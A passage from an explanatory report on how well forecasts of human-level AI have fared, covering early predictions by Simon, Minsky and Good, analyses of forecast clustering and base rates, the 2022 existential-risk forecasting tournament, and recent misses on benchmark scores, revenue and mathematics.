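| None noticeable | 3% |

The survey asked about traits such as empathy, curiosity, confidence and the willingness to think deeply, although the word "native" suggests something inborn. Half of the experts expected AI to do more harm than good to deep thinking. A person who stops working things out because a chatbot does it has lost a habit, and a child who grew up without the chatbot could still learn it.

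The top two rows add up to 61%, which is the share of responding experts who expected deep change, not the probability that it will happen. The researchers describe both canvasses as nonscientific, with nonrandom samples. If people who expected deep change were twice as likely to respond as people who didn't, a group in which 44% expected it would produce the same 61%. The experts also didn't say how confident they were, and nobody defined "deep and meaningful" precisely enough to check the answer in 2035.

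Essays are even harder to turn into probabilities. The 2040 question was how life "will have changed" and what would be gained and lost, which assumes change. Contributors wrote about what they found most significant, and someone who left out a subject may have thought it unlikely, obvious or dull. If 20 of the 166 writers had predicted that people would fall in love with chatbots, the other 146 would not necessarily have disagreed.

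A canvass of this kind is much more useful for finding things worth forecasting. Nell Watson, who heads a European office for responsible AI, wrote in the 2035 collection that AI partners could make human relationships seem unnecessarily difficult. A forecaster could turn that into a question about how many adults will live with a partner in 2035, or how many children they will have. The second question would bear on genetic evolution, because AI can affect the selection differential only if it changes who has children.

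## How past and recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts of human-level AI go back to the 1950s, and the dates many of them predicted have already passed. The early ones expected far too much too soon. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, at least in test scores and revenue. Forecasts of how many adults will live with a partner in 2035 can't be checked for another nine years.

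### Dates that passed

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who read many old forecasts in their original context, dates the prediction to 1960. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* attributes it to a 1965 book, and American Heritage (2001) gives the deadline as 1985.

Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it unclear whether Simon meant anything like human-level AI. Even on this milder reading the forecast failed, because the machines of 1985 could not do most human work at any price. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within 10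 years. It took 40 years for one to beat the reigning champion in a match.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling it one of the hardest scientific problems ever attempted. A bolder forecast often attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. The reporter had also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and another researcher in the article complained of imaginary quotations.

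Unusually, the mathematician I. J. Good gave margins of error for his forecasts, but the margins were much too narrow. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, give or take 10 years.

These men were more optimistic than their colleagues. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. If the middle group's answers were evenly spread, the median was about 2014. That was still too early, but it was roughly two decades after Minsky's "generation" ended. The 42% who said more than 50 years were right on any strict definition of human-level intelligence.

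According to AI Impacts, published forecasts lean early because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off. He gave no date, so a list of dated forecasts would omit his prediction.

### The habit of saying twenty years

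In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. In 34 cases, or 36%, the predicted date was 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made.

They tested two popular explanations of how people choose dates. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. This fits the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other is that forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make their work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. Forecasts do cluster in that range, though this doesn't prove the motive.

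NEORIS's forecast of 2040 was 21 years ahead, which puts it inside the cluster. The comparison is loose because the firm was predicting a "transcendental shift" rather than human-level AI, but it is a reason to suspect that the date came from habit. The date could still be right, since even a forecast made out of habit can be correct.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, with 34% and 39% in the cluster. Sarma and colleagues were still citing this result in 2026, but it rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data has no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala apparently used records whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appear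 on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped an edited version of the data by who made each prediction.

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

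The groups differ a great deal, although some are very small. People who had chosen to work on AGI gave the earliest dates, as one would expect if optimists are more likely to enter the field. The cluster is also weaker than it first looked, since the same 36% now covers a range about 50% wider. It may also reflect the habits of a small circle of people, since Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a version of this collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

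None of this shows whether experts are more accurate. It shows only that they give different dates.

### What a base rate can say

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed has been wrong, but that would also be true the day before human-level AI arrived, so a base rate has to come from something other than a count of failed forecasts. One approach is to use the length of time people have been trying to build it.

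Laplace's rule gives the chance of success on the next attempt as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. If AI research began in 1956 and each year counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance (1.5%) of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, finds severe problems with this calculation. The most obvious is that the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, so in 1956 it would have put even odds on AGI within a year. Davidson lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting chance. In the simplest version, if the first attempt has a 1 in *N* chance, then after *n* failures the chance of success within the next *k* attempts is

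*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. The table compares it with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, for AGI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person.

| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2040, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2040, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 24% | 16% |
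| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 3.7% |

Years are a poor measure of attempts, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so Davidson also counts attempts in researcher-years and in computing. For example, if one attempt is the research done in an average year between 1957 and 2020, and the field works three times as fast from 2021, the 16 years to 2036 contain 48 attempts. The 4.2% in the table then becomes 48/411, or 12%.

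Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. Hadshar reproduces a forecasting team's note that the approach gave 13% by 2060, which implies about 9% by 2040. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, went too far in calling the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI would be. The method does show that a long history of failure is compatible with a chance well above zero, but its answer depends heavily on a starting chance that somebody has to make up.

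The last column of the table shows a bigger weakness. When each year counts as one attempt, the method takes into account only whether each attempt succeeded, so six more years without AGI lower the estimate for 2040, even though AI improved enormously in those years. Davidson's 8% is best read as a 2021 estimate based on how long people had been trying to build AGI, with little information about their progress.

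### Forecasts that came too late

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI later did.

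| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying each column gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this treats the four outcomes as independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they were closer to one surprise than to four, and it would be rash to conclude that experts are 65 times as credible.

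The same caution helped the superforecasters on a question about carbon capture. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. But across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, and neither did the median of everyone's forecasts.

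Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored a later set of forecasts in October 2026, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
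| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both test scores. He blames his misses on two errors. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also mistook low scores for slow progress. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, adding two points per period gives 12% after four more periods, while doubling each period gives 64%. Doubling can't continue past 100%, but it is usually the better guess when scores are low.

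Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment. The errors in the table therefore don't show that people underestimated AI in every respect.

A survey of 421 people, most of whom expected human-level AI soon, had more mixed results. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for one programming test and too low for a cybersecurity test. They expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

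The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because the survey was still open when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. AI Digest, which ran the survey, notes that this score already exceeded the median forecast of everyone who had answered before the announcement. Those people were forecasting a full year ahead, and o3 passed their median within weeks.

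### The mathematics surprise

The largest recent error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the listed problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

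Other forecasters did only slightly better. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala explained why such dates are hard to predict. They distinguished "grind", progress through steady work and money, from insight. A manager can use similar projects to estimate how long grind will take. Mathematicians rarely try to estimate when someone will solve a famous problem, because nobody knows which idea is missing or how close anyone is to it. Forecasters in 2024 assumed such problems required rare human insight. Companies turned part of the work into grind by training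 models on problems with checkable answers and then letting them try many approaches.

The rest of human-level AI is much less certain to arrive earlier than forecast. A computer can check a proof more easily than it can check whether a nurse calmed a frightened patient or whether a research question was worth asking. A 27-year error in a forecast about mathematics is therefore a poor reason to move every other date 27 years earlier.

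### What company leaders predicted

People who run AI companies have mostly erred in the other direction, expecting advances too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked one as correct, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Among the misses, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

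Five predictions are far too few to give a success rate, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It can also grade a different claim from the one someone made. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The site marked this as a miss because the number of radiologists grew. That growth shows hospitals still needed radiologists, but it doesn't test Hinton's first claim, which was about how well machines would read scans.

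Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. He finds that they were only a little too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months usually took 6 to 18 months. This is compatible with the Ledger's verdicts, because a forecast that comes true a year late is a complete miss at its deadline but may still be better than one that was ten years out. Musk's forecast had still not come true a year after its deadline, at least if "smarter than any human" means smarter at everything.

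Todd's rule multiplies the time a company leader predicts by one to three. In January 2026 Amodei expected models to perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Under the rule, that becomes one to six years, or early 2027 to early 2032. But Todd derived the rule from 18 months of short-term forecasts, and nobody knows whether the same factor applies to longer ones.

### Forecasts ten years ahead

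There is very little evidence on whether anyone can forecast AI a decade or more ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the best-known research on expert prediction. Muehlhauser cites Tetlock's 2005 book among the studies that found experts to be relatively poor forecasters. Tetlock's later work found that the combined forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts on well-specified questions, which do not include the date of AGI.

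Drawing on psychological research, Armstrong and Sotala say experts tend to do well when the task repeats, they quickly learn whether their last answer was right, and the problem breaks into parts. A weather forecaster gets feedback every day, but someone who forecasts AGI for 2040 gets none for years and can't try again afterwards. Forecasters can improve these conditions by breaking the problem up and making shorter-term predictions along the way, as Cotra and the *AI 2027* team did.

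Small errors also grow the further ahead a forecast looks. If someone expects METR's time horizon to double every seven months and it actually doubles every four, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 7,400 after ten. That forecaster could easily do reasonably well on a one-year test.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled short-term questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This was a weak test because almost everyone could do well on the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events. But similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about how those scores relate to human-level AI.

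The next useful results will come in 2030. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts in the field put it at 9%, though only five such experts answered. The 2030 results will test forecasts made only eight years ahead, not ten or twenty.

Sarma and colleagues find that a single team or person usually builds each influential forecasting model, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or vary the assumptions. Such checks can't show that a date is right, but they can catch mistakes before 2040. For example, other researchers found the misread column in Armstrong and Sotala's data only because the data was public.

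### When the errors run both ways

Past errors are not a safe reason to move every forecast date later, as someone who remembers Simon and Minsky might, or earlier, as someone who has read Todd might. This is partly because the errors concern different things. The early forecasters expected AI to match people in general too soon, while recent ones mainly underestimated test scores, mathematics and revenue. AI can keep passing tests sooner than expected while the last and hardest human tasks take longer than expected.

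The older record is also lopsided because, until human-level AI arrives, a predicted date can be shown to be too early but not too late. If someone in 1970 predicted 2100 and human-level AI arrives in 2035, the forecast will have been 65 years too late, but no list of failed forecasts contains it yet. Test scores can come in above or below a forecast, so the recent errors are better evidence of bias than the old ones, though only in forecasts of test scores.

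Forecasters also learn from their errors. Todd thinks he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters had also raised their expectations by spring 2026. An evaluator who shifts forecasters' new dates earlier because their old ones were too late may be correcting the same error twice.

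When forecasts have missed by a lot in both directions, it is better to keep the central date and widen the range around it. How this changes the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2040 depends on the central date. The table below gives that chance for two invented forecasters writing at the end of 2026, one with a median at the end of 2033 and the other at the end of 2045. Each column assumes that the true wait falls within the stated factor of the forecaster's estimate about two times in three.

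| Median date | Within a factor of 1.25 | Within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | over 99% | 84% |
| 2045 | 9% | 33% |

More doubt makes the first forecaster less sure of 2040 and the second much less sure that 2040 is too early. They started 90 percentage points apart and end up about 50 apart, though neither changes their central date. This calculation assumes that a wait twice as long as expected is as likely as one half as long. A factor of 2 may be too small. Good allowed for a factor of 1.5 in 1959 and was off by a factor of more than 3, and the researchers surveyed in 2024 were off by a factor of about 17 on the mathematics problem.

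A range that wide is of little use unless new evidence can narrow it, so it helps to state in advance which evidence would do so. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasts of a late AGI will need revision once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it automates more than half of AI research. METR's measurements were at about one working week in November 2026, so the first condition was close to being met. The early forecasts need a similar test, and Lifland's team has provided one by predicting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If companies develop AI as fast as they can and no such system exists by the end of 2028, the case for very early dates will be considerably weaker.
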